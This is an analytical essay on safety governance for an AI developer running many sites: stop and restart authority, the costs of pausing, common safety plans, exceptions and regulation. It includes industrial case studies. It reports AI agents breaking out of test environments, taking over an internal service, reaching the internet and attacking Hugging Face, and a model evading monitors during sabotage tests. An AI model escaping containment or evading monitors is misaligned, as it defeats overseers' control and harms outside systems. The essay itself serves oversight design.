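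In partner regions, the person checking safety may work for the cloud company, in which case the developer can't decide that person's pay or promotion. The developer can instead leave the partner's inspectors in place and add a representative of its own, roughly as the Navy does at private shipyards. In the invented developer with 25 sites, 21 are near-identical partner regions, and three or four representatives could cover them by reading logs and repeating a random sample of the partners' checks. The other four sites would have an officer each. With only seven or eight people in these roles, the head of the central safety function could speak to each one privately every two weeks, as the Navy's director does with field heads.

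Qualified site safety officers will be hard to find. Most will have to come from the training teams, and many will hope to return to them. A developer can keep officers from overseeing their former projects, pay them researchers' salaries from a central budget, and guarantee them a good post afterwards. If oversight pays less or offers poor career prospects, the best engineers will avoid it, and the remaining officers will find it hard to argue with a research lead who knows the system better.

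## Who may stop work and who may restart it

A site safety officer with a secure career can warn honestly about a dangerous run, but the warning alone does not stop it. Stop authority lets the officer halt the run first and argue with the line manager afterwards.

The authority to stop work is stronger than advice, such as the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which those in charge may decline. It also differs from a veto, which applies before work starts. A NASA specialist can hold up a launch by refusing to accept a risk, but a veto can't be used against a hazard that first appears halfway through a training run. Permission to restart is a separate power, because an engineer on call overnight needs to be able to stop a run but doesn't need to be able to restart it alone.

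### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Safety rules usually let many people stop work and few people restart it. An unnecessary stop wastes some time and money, while a premature restart can bring the danger back. Restarting also requires more knowledge than stopping. One alarming log entry can justify a stop, but before a restart somebody has to know what went wrong, whether the repair works and whether the same fault exists elsewhere.

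OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in shows that the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations too early in July 2026. Agents under test had taken control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to the test environments. Responders took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, removed a shared password and blocked the routes they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI found that agents were back on the internet the next day, through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service, and by 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face. The repair dealt with the faults responders had found, but the evaluation still contained tasks that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks kept probing for a way out.

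### How far a stop reaches

A stop can cover one workload, one site or every site. A wider stop disrupts more work and surprises more people, so it makes sense to let fewer people order the widest ones. In July, however, OpenAI's responders had to stop work by categories that did not match its sites.

On 19 July OpenAI began halting runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and by 20 July it had blocked the test everywhere. That day it also shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A container is a sealed-off environment for running code, so the shutdown affected many unrelated workloads. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models involved. Six days later they found another saved version from the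 same family that was still handling a little traffic, and they shut that down too.

A developer that wants to stop a model everywhere needs an up-to-date list of where each version runs. Without one, somebody may declare the stop complete while a copy is still running.

The table suggests how the invented developer with 25 sites might divide these powers.

| What stops | Who may stop it | Who approves the restart |
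|---|---|---|
| One workload | Anyone working on it, the site safety officer or an automatic monitor | The site safety officer, once the line manager shows what has changed |
| One site | The site safety officer or the central safety function | The central safety function |
| One model, wherever it runs | The central safety function's duty officer, or the officer leading for a shared run | The head of the central safety function |
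| Every site | The duty officer for a few hours; the chief executive for longer | The chief executive and the head of the central safety function, jointly |

The last row has a time limit because 21 of the 25 sites serve customers. Some customers may use the model to defend their own networks, so switching it off everywhere creates another danger. A duty officer who suspects a flaw in a released model can often restrict one ability, such as running code, and keep the rest of the service going.

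### What it costs to wait

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a workload costs $200,000 and a real breach would cost $50 million. If a stop reliably prevents the breach, it is worth the money whenever the chance of a real problem is above 0.4% (200,000 ÷ 50,000,000). An hour's pause in a run using a tenth of Anthropic's computing capacity would cost about $200,000, at the rates in its filing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts consulted by Fortune put the cost of the computing OpenAI used just to investigate the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million. Legal fees, repairs and other companies' losses would add to the cost of the breach.

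Suppose the site manager bears the full cost of the stop, through a missed target, but only 5% of the cost of a breach. A breach would then cost the manager $2.5 million, so the manager would wait to stop work until the chance of a real problem reached 8%. Between 0.4% and 8%, stopping is better for the company but worse for the manager. At 3%, the company should expect to lose $1.5 million by carrying on and the manager only $75,000, so a manager who considered only the site's figures would carry on.

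This is a good reason to give the decision to someone outside production. Even a careful and honest manager would have this problem, because they would be responding to the costs the company assigns them. A company could also correct the mismatch by charging safety stops to a central budget. If the manager then bore 5% of both costs, their threshold would fall back to 0.4%. This is worth doing, but the manager would still face the pressure of a release date, which may well matter more to them than the budget.

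Moving the decision outside production can create the opposite bias. An officer who bears none of the cost of a stop but would be blamed for a breach has a reason to stop work at almost any sign of trouble. If the chance of a breach is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $5,000, and a $200,000 stop is a waste. The central safety function should therefore publish the cost of its stops but not penalise officers for stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

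### False alarms and interrupted safety work

At the 0.4% threshold, 249 of 250 stops turn out to be unnecessary. This will look like incompetence to managers, although in the example a sensible policy produces this result. It becomes a real problem when alarms are common and nearly all of them are false.

Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts a year, only one of them is real, and each stop costs $200,000. Stopping work for every alert would cost $200 million a year to prevent a $50 million breach. If reviewers could quickly clear 900 of the false alerts, they would stop work 100 times, for a total of $20 million, which is less than the breach would cost.

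However, if reviewers are so tired that they mistakenly clear the real alert more than 60% of the time, the 100 stops do more harm than good. No one could have carefully reviewed every alarm that sounded at BP's Toledo refinery before the fatal fire. A developer with too many alerts has to improve the monitor or hire more reviewers, because telling the same people to try harder is unlikely to help for long.

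A stop can also delay safety research, because researchers who study how models deceive their overseers often use the same clusters as the team training the next model. If each stop also delayed safety research worth $100,000, the threshold would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. Only a far larger loss would overturn the argument. A two-week stop at $5 million a day, however, would cost $70 million, more than the loss from the hypothetical breach, unless the idle chips can be used for other work. Justifying a pause that long would take either a much worse possible accident or much stronger evidence.

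There is a case for allowing a short stop on weak evidence, while people find out whether the alarm is real, and for deciding separately whether to stop for longer. That case depends on the short stop causing little disruption and on somebody using the time to investigate.

### Davis-Besse: waiting for proof

In the autumn of 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether to order the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down for an inspection. At another plant, cracks had appeared in the nozzles, the vertical tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling anyway.

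The NRC was independent of the plant and had good reason to worry. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what the NRC knew. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. Nobody had recently examined all the nozzles at Davis-Besse, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. In September, NRC staff judged that continued operation would satisfy only one of five safety principles, and they later doubted that one too.

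Any leak from the nozzles would have broken the plant's operating rules and allowed the NRC to close it. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, and the only way to get it was to shut down the reactor and look. They drafted an order on the looser ground that a hazard might exist. The agency had no guidance on how much evidence such an order required, so officials used guidance written for changes to operating licences.

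At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted and dropped the order. An NRC official later called the measures "window dressing". Staff did think the assigned operator would make a real difference, but later learned that FirstEnergy had meant to give the task to someone who already had other duties.

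The NRC estimated that cracked nozzles added about 1 in 18,500 per year to the chance of damage to the reactor core. That was more than five times the level at which it would normally refuse a licence change under its guidance. Officials defended the figure by arguing that the extra operation would last only seven weeks. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion.

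NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that the inspection began with the refuelling shutdown on 16 February. On 7 March FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's six-inch-thick lid. Acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through to a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the pressure. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way and the emergency systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

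The hole predated the delay and had probably been growing for years. The reactor ran without incident until February, but the delay left people living near the plant exposed to the danger for seven more weeks.

The NRC's reasons for agreeing to it are still in dispute. Its Inspector General concluded that staff had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised that report, according to the trade magazine ENR, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the Inspector General's conclusion. The records were thin, and the NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy its written reasons.

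If the Inspector General was right, people outside production can still give too much weight to the cost of a shutdown. Either way, the NRC's independence had not settled how much evidence was enough to justify one. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance on when to shut a plant down, and the NRC disagreed. A developer's common plan should specify in advance how strong a suspicion must be to stop work, and it should never require proof that can only be obtained by stopping.

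The NRC was much stricter about the restart. It kept Davis-Besse closed for two years, and a special panel considered FirstEnergy's attitude to safety as well as its repairs. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004 on conditions that included an independent assessment of that attitude every year for five years.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face attack deal with doubt in the opposite way. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a series of stops. The reasons for the stops were the attack itself and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework.

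Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference (generating output) in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower and safer way to run code. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

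OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries many actions, which may include using tools, and learns from rewards. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. In mid-August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments.

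Safety and alignment workloads had first priority for that move, which partly addresses the concern about interrupted safety work. But they still had to wait, and the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. OpenAI did not give a total cost for the pause.

The most useful part for other developers is OpenAI's rule for uncertain alarms. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the regulator wanted proof of danger before it would stop the plant.

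On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security tools, and took full control of a machine in its cloud systems. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the theft. To pause the evaluation then, responders would also have had to trace the alert to it, which nobody had yet done.

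OpenAI is developing tools that will let responders find and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. It is also building a way to end an evaluation if nobody answers the on-call alert, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, according to its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, but does not name them. These changes are needed because on-call staff decided on 27 June that an evaluation already linked to suspicious activity did not have to stop.

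### The rule fails its first public test

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were confused about whether it should stop, and someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

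If this was one of the severe alerts that the August rule covers, the run should have stopped some two hours earlier. OpenAI considered the incident much less serious than some of its earlier ones, and the agent gained little from it. Still, the delay is discouraging only a month after the company published the rule. Automation may have contributed, because people who expect a machine to stop a run can mistake its failure for a sign that no stop is necessary. An instruction to stop the run by hand if the automatic stop has not worked within, say, five minutes would remove that doubt.

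OpenAI first stopped the affected run and, some days later, all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said in advance that the pause would end once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out another round of attacks on its own defences. For the second condition, it had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. This restart was much better than the one on 7 July because OpenAI had looked for faults it did not yet know about.

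The decision to resume training was nevertheless OpenAI's own. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

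It is unclear whether the hold on the largest planned run has ended. OpenAI's general announcement in October covered its frontier models, but neither newspaper's account mentions that run. Either way, more pauses are likely, since OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

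### What other developers commit to

Anthropic also paused some training in 2026, stopping work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. One involved unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a new system that scans a model's actions as it works. If an action looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, the system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August rule instead allows a suspect task to continue while people investigate. Stopping first is safer if a model can do serious damage in a few minutes. It also disrupts little work, because only one task ends and the rest of the run continues.

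Promises to pause in future are weaker. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain abilities in its models, but softened that language in February 2026. OpenAI says it will slow or stop developing systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, which leaves OpenAI to judge what is sufficient. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable limits on its pace instead of ad hoc decisions.

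Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. This is a sound minimum, and OpenAI's failed shutdown in September suggests that developers should test this ability regularly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule goes further by creating a duty to stop a model.

Developers also need to prepare for stopping an agent mid-task, because an agent halted halfway through changing a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. They can reduce that risk by having agents work in small steps that engineers can undo, and by keeping the logs and monitors running after the agent has stopped.

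## One plan for all sites and the differences it allows

When one site stops a dangerous workload, staff at the other sites have to decide whether their own work is dangerous in the same way. They will reach the same answer only if they share a definition of danger, so the common plan has to include one. The plan also has to set limits on how much the rules may differ between sites, because a research cluster running unfinished models and a cloud region serving customers cannot follow all the same rules.

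### What the plan contains

A common plan needs the hazards it covers, the thresholds at which each hazard requires action, the safeguards a site must then have, the people who must act, and a procedure for approved exceptions. The table gives one possible entry for the invented developer with 25 sites.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent reaches a system it has no permission to use |
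| Threshold | Any workload with tools, if the model can exploit unknown software flaws without human help |
| Safeguards | No live internet access; a record of every command, kept where the agent cannot alter it; human review of serious alerts within 30 minutes |
| Named duties | The workload's owner sets its permissions; the site safety officer tests the isolation every week; a named engineer in the central safety function maintains the monitor |
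| Exceptions | The head of the central safety function decides, for 30 days at most |

A rule such as "Use strong isolation for dangerous models" has a vague threshold, because each site would decide which models are dangerous. OpenAI's August 2026 rules are more exact. They require its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. For Astra, they require monitoring whenever the model uses tools, whatever the purpose. OpenAI had previously concentrated on frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work, and its monitoring did not cover every other run with tools. Under the newer rules, anyone with access to the records can list the workloads that require monitoring and count how many have it.

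Duties need names too, since Rickover's objection to shared responsibility applies to any check that the plan assigns to "the research team".

AI developers' published safety policies supply part of a common plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they share features such as conditions for halting development, timetables for evaluations, and arrangements for accountability and for updating the policy. The common elements don't include a procedure for exceptions at individual sites. This is understandable, since the policies are mainly promises about models, but it means that a developer can't use its published policy alone as a common plan for 25 sites.

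### The same rule or the same protection

A plan can set an identical rule for all sites, such as "Every site runs version 7 of the agent monitor," or it can set a level of protection and let each site choose how to reach it, such as "No agent acts outside its permissions for more than 30 minutes without a person knowing."

Identical rules are easy to check, even for someone who knows little about the site, and a manager in a hurry can't argue that a less demanding arrangement is just as good. But if the shared plan has a flaw, every site has it. Identical rules can also produce very unequal protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents at each site try to reach forbidden systems 100 times a year. On a training campus with no internet access, the network blocks 99 of the attempts, and a monitor that catches half of the rest misses one breach every two years. The environment for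 internal coding agents needs more connections, so its network blocks only 80 attempts. The same monitor would miss ten breaches a year there. To match the campus, it would have to catch 97.5% of the remaining 20 attempts.

A rule about the level of protection would reveal that difference only if somebody could measure it. Nobody knows these percentages accurately for AI agents, and they change with each new model. So someone has to judge whether two quite different arrangements are about equally safe, and a site under pressure will tend to judge its own generously.

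OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a plan of this kind, with different protections at different stages. While OpenAI is training a model and is less sure how it will behave, it depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which limit what the model can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start using a model for practical work, the model needs wider access, so OpenAI relies more on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and on other controls in the surrounding system. A model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

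This is a sensible way to treat sites that do different work, but only if the later protections are good enough to replace the sandbox. The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Its better behaviour may well outweigh the greater difficulty of monitoring it, but that is a judgement, and the research lead who wants the model in use should not be the one who makes it.

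A developer will probably want some rules that are identical at every site and others that sites can meet in different ways. Identical rules suit anything that has to work across sites, such as the format of alerts, the command that stops a workload and the permissions for copying weights. If two sites use different stop commands, a duty officer may lose minutes looking up the right one. For most other safeguards, it is better to set the level of protection centrally and have someone outside the site approve how the site achieves it.

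### Approved exceptions

Even under a good plan, a site sometimes can't yet meet a requirement. An approved exception lets the work continue temporarily if it has an owner, a compensating measure and an end date. The owner is the person who must close the gap, and the compensating measure reduces the same danger in another way until then. On the end date, the site either complies or stops the work.

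Suppose a site has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year with a certain safeguard and a 10% chance without it. Going without the safeguard for one month adds about 0.75 percentage points (9 ÷ 12) to that year's risk. If a compensating measure lowers the yearly chance to 3%, a one-month exception adds only about 0.17 points, which a company might reasonably accept. Each renewal would look as harmless as the first, but a full year of them adds two points, making the site's risk three times that of sites that kept the safeguard.

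NASA had this problem before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. In 1985, after finding damage to seals in the shuttle's boosters, it imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until engineers had dealt with the seal problem. The manager of the booster project then waived the constraint for six launches in a row. The presidential commission that investigated the accident in 1986 found that senior officials responsible for approving Challenger's last launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Each waiver was on record, but the same level of the organisation had imposed the constraint and waived it.

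Exceptions can also undermine one another. A cluster might get permission to run without full network isolation because it has a good monitor. Later, somebody else lets it switch off the monitor for repairs, believing the cluster is isolated. Both decisions are reasonable given what each person knew, but together they leave the cluster with neither protection. The central safety function can prevent this by keeping one register of exceptions, sorted by site, and checking the existing entries before it approves a new one.

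The register also helps with revising the plan. If 18 of the 21 partner regions need the same exception, the rule is probably wrong for partner regions.

### BP's five refineries

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The accident injured more than 170 people and killed 15 contractors who were working in or near temporary trailers that stood too close to the unit.

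The US Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP commission an independent review of safety culture and corporate oversight at all its US refineries. BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. One of its members, Admiral Bowman, had until 2004 run Naval Reactors, which had about the most centralised safety system in American industry.

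The panel found that BP had given the managers of its five US refineries wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). BP also had not made clear who was responsible for process safety or how it would hold them accountable. Each refinery had developed its own safety culture.

BP did pay close attention to personal safety, which covers falls, vehicle accidents and similar injuries. Its injury rate was falling, and managers took that as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. This was a serious mistake, because personal injuries and process accidents have different causes and occur at very different rates. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1% yearly chance of a major explosion. If a safety campaign halves the injuries, managers will see it within a year. If the chance of an explosion meanwhile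 doubles to 2%, they will probably see nothing, because the chance of getting through ten years without an explosion only falls from 90% to 82%. The panel warned in its opening statement that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean all is well, and can breed complacency.

BP therefore had a company-wide measure for the common, less deadly hazard but no adequate company-wide expectations for the rare one that could kill 15 people at once. The panel recommended, among other things, a single process-safety management system, clearer accountability, better indicators and an independent monitor reporting to the board. BP created its central safety function only after its next disaster, in 2010.

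The panel did not compare BP with similar companies that had a stronger common plan, so its findings can't show how many accidents such a plan prevents. They do show that giving sites wide discretion can leave head office with a reassuring number and little knowledge of the main danger. An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake, because the share of harmful customer requests that a model refuses is simple to count and may improve every month while the isolation of the research clusters gets worse. A plan that lists each hazard separately, with its own measure, makes that decline harder to miss.

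### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army test site in Utah, produced anthrax spores for research. Its laboratory treated the spores with gamma radiation to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories, many of which were developing tests and detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that a supposedly dead sample from Dugway could still grow.

GAO later put the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, although some people who might have been exposed took antibiotics as a precaution.

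The Defense Department's review, published in July 2015, found that the department's laboratories used different procedures to kill spores and to check for survivors. It also found that scientists had no well-tested common standard for either step. Investigators found live spores in more than half of the batches that Dugway still had in store.

A test for surviving spores can miss them. Suppose a vial contains ten live spores among millions of dead ones, and a technician tries to grow bacteria from 5% of the contents. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), so the vial would usually pass. Radiation can also damage spores without killing them, and some may recover too slowly to show up in a short test.

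The laboratories all agreed that the spores had to be dead before they left the building. In that sense they already had a rule about the level of protection, with freedom to choose the means. But they had no dependable common test of whether the means worked. Imposing one laboratory's procedure on the others would have been risky too, because if the Department had chosen Dugway's, several laboratories might have shipped live anthrax.

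After the review, the Department made the Secretary of the Army responsible for biosafety at all its laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins. The Army set up a central office for the work, and the Department began to standardise procedures. GAO reported in September 2018 that the Department had carried out only 18 of the 35 recommendations from the Army's own investigation and was still working on the other 17. The central programme addressed the right problem, but three years later the Department had not yet developed a way to measure whether the changes were effective.

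Like "inactivated", the word "isolated" can mean different things at different AI sites. Staff at one cluster might call it isolated because a program there failed to open a website. Another team might use the word only after its strongest agents had tried for a week to break out and failed. A developer can let the two clusters use different equipment, but it should put both through the same attacks before either runs a dangerous model. OpenAI's attacks on its own research environments are a good basis for such a test if every site faces them.

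### What the law requires of AI developers

Three sets of rules now require large AI developers to have something like a common plan. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It places the most duties on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year in revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers its risk thresholds and safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, its response to serious incidents and its internal governance. The company must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days of making it.

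California's law also covers risks from a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A law limited to released products would miss research clusters and internal agents. Companies must regularly send to the state summaries of their assessments of these risks.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, its framework requirements closely follow those in California's law, but it sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer that operates in both states can probably write one framework for both.

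The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who does what. Developers of the most capable models can choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from such models, into four parts. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research are responsible for the risks that their work creates. At least one other executive, who may not also run research or product development, supports and monitors them. Internal or external auditors check that the whole system works.

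This closely resembles the three lines model, but it is stricter because it bans holding two of these jobs at once. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer would be hard to reconcile with the Code if that post included the monitoring duty.

All three sets of rules apply to companies and models, and none requires a separate plan or a named safety officer for each site. Under the Code, companies should define responsibilities at every level of the organisation, which a regulator could reasonably read as including sites. Without that reading, a developer could publish an excellent framework and let 25 sites each interpret it differently, much as BP did with its refineries. The legal duty to follow the published framework gives regulators some leverage, but regulators would first have to learn how the sites differ.

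### Internal use and legal entities in developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, the safeguards must also apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so Critical is the more important threshold for research clusters.

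Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cyberattack ability. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions, and monitoring of everything it did, including its written reasoning. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. These measures go well beyond what the framework spells out. They apply wherever the model runs, so in principle a site that starts running Astra comes under the stricter rules that day.

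OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its document for regulators and covers California's law and the EU Code. Its risk assessments apply to OpenAI's released models and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the danger is that a model might circumvent oversight. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into numbered tiers. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. This tier is almost the same as the Critical level in the older framework.

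OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. This is partly justified because the law fixes certain definitions and a company may want stricter ones. But a site safety officer reading about a "Tier 3" model should not have to work out whether the rules for "Critical" models apply. The common plan can avoid this by giving each model one internal label and listing beside it every legal and voluntary duty that the label triggers.

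When OpenAI accepts a remaining risk under the regulatory framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This practice would be worth copying in any common plan. A site could use such conditions alongside the end date of an exception. For example, if a site may run without a monitor for 30 days because its models are weak, the exception should end at once when a stronger model arrives.

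The framework also divides legal duties between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Important changes to the framework go to the Irish board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

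This arrangement gives European regulators a company to deal with, but the hazard extends beyond Europe. The Irish board oversees the risks of a model that may have been trained in Texas and that runs with the same weights on several continents. Suppose the Irish directors concluded that the model's safeguards were too weak and the American leadership disagreed. The Irish company could presumably stop offering the model in the EU, but copies would still be running elsewhere, and an attack launched from one of them could reach Europe just as easily. The framework does not specify how the two companies would settle such a disagreement. A simple remedy would be to apply a safety objection from either company to every site until the central safety function has ruled on it.

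The framework makes little distinction between facilities. In it, OpenAI promises physical access controls and inspections wherever its unreleased weights are held, and restricts running models' outside connections by default. OpenAI has also promised "recommended security controls" for outside organisations that test its models in higher-risk work. If those controls remain recommendations, a testing partner could run Astra under weaker protection than OpenAI requires of itself, even though the model would pose the same danger.

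Other developers also organise their plans around models. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended the company's safety reviews from outside releases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This is a welcome change because such a model could do damage long before any customer used it. However, a single site could still run a small deployment with very wide permissions without triggering this review.

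### When another company serves the model

A developer can apply the common plan to its own research cluster, but has to negotiate to apply it in a partner's cloud. These negotiations have multiplied because developers now sell the same models through several clouds. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models ended in April 2026, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* (2026). By October, customers could get them from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is also available on all three and from Anthropic directly.

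A developer may have little control over a site that runs its models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service and runs them in accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Many businesses want this because it keeps their prompts away from the developers, but it also prevents the people who know a model best from seeing how customers use it.

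Anthropic tried to change this in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep this data for 30 days, and its staff might read it. With every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, such data had stayed inside AWS.

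Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies keeping data on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Fifty questions about a network may add up to an attack even if each seems innocent, so a filter that examines each request separately can miss the pattern. Anthropic applies its rules for covered models wherever it offers them: "These policies follow the model." This is the right principle for a hazard that is the same in every region.

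Businesses with sensitive data objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement by early September. AWS now keeps the data itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and checking it automatically, and AWS staff may read what the software flags. AWS does not share the stored material with Anthropic.

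Anthropic thus replaced an identical rule, under which it held the data itself, with one that aims at similar protection by other means. The wording is slightly mismatched, since Anthropic's policy requires storage for at least 30 days and AWS promises to store the data for at most 30. Both conditions are met only if AWS deletes the data on exactly the thirtieth day. AWS may do this, but a common plan should not depend on it.

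The table compares how this works for two kinds of model on Bedrock.

| Question | Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI models under Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who screens users? | AWS customers can use it once they accept possible review by AWS | OpenAI approves each organisation |
| Who sees the logs? | AWS stores all traffic; its staff may read flagged items | AWS stores flagged traffic for automated checks |
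| Who can cut off access? | AWS, for breaches of its terms or failure to answer questions | AWS on the same grounds; OpenAI at its own discretion |

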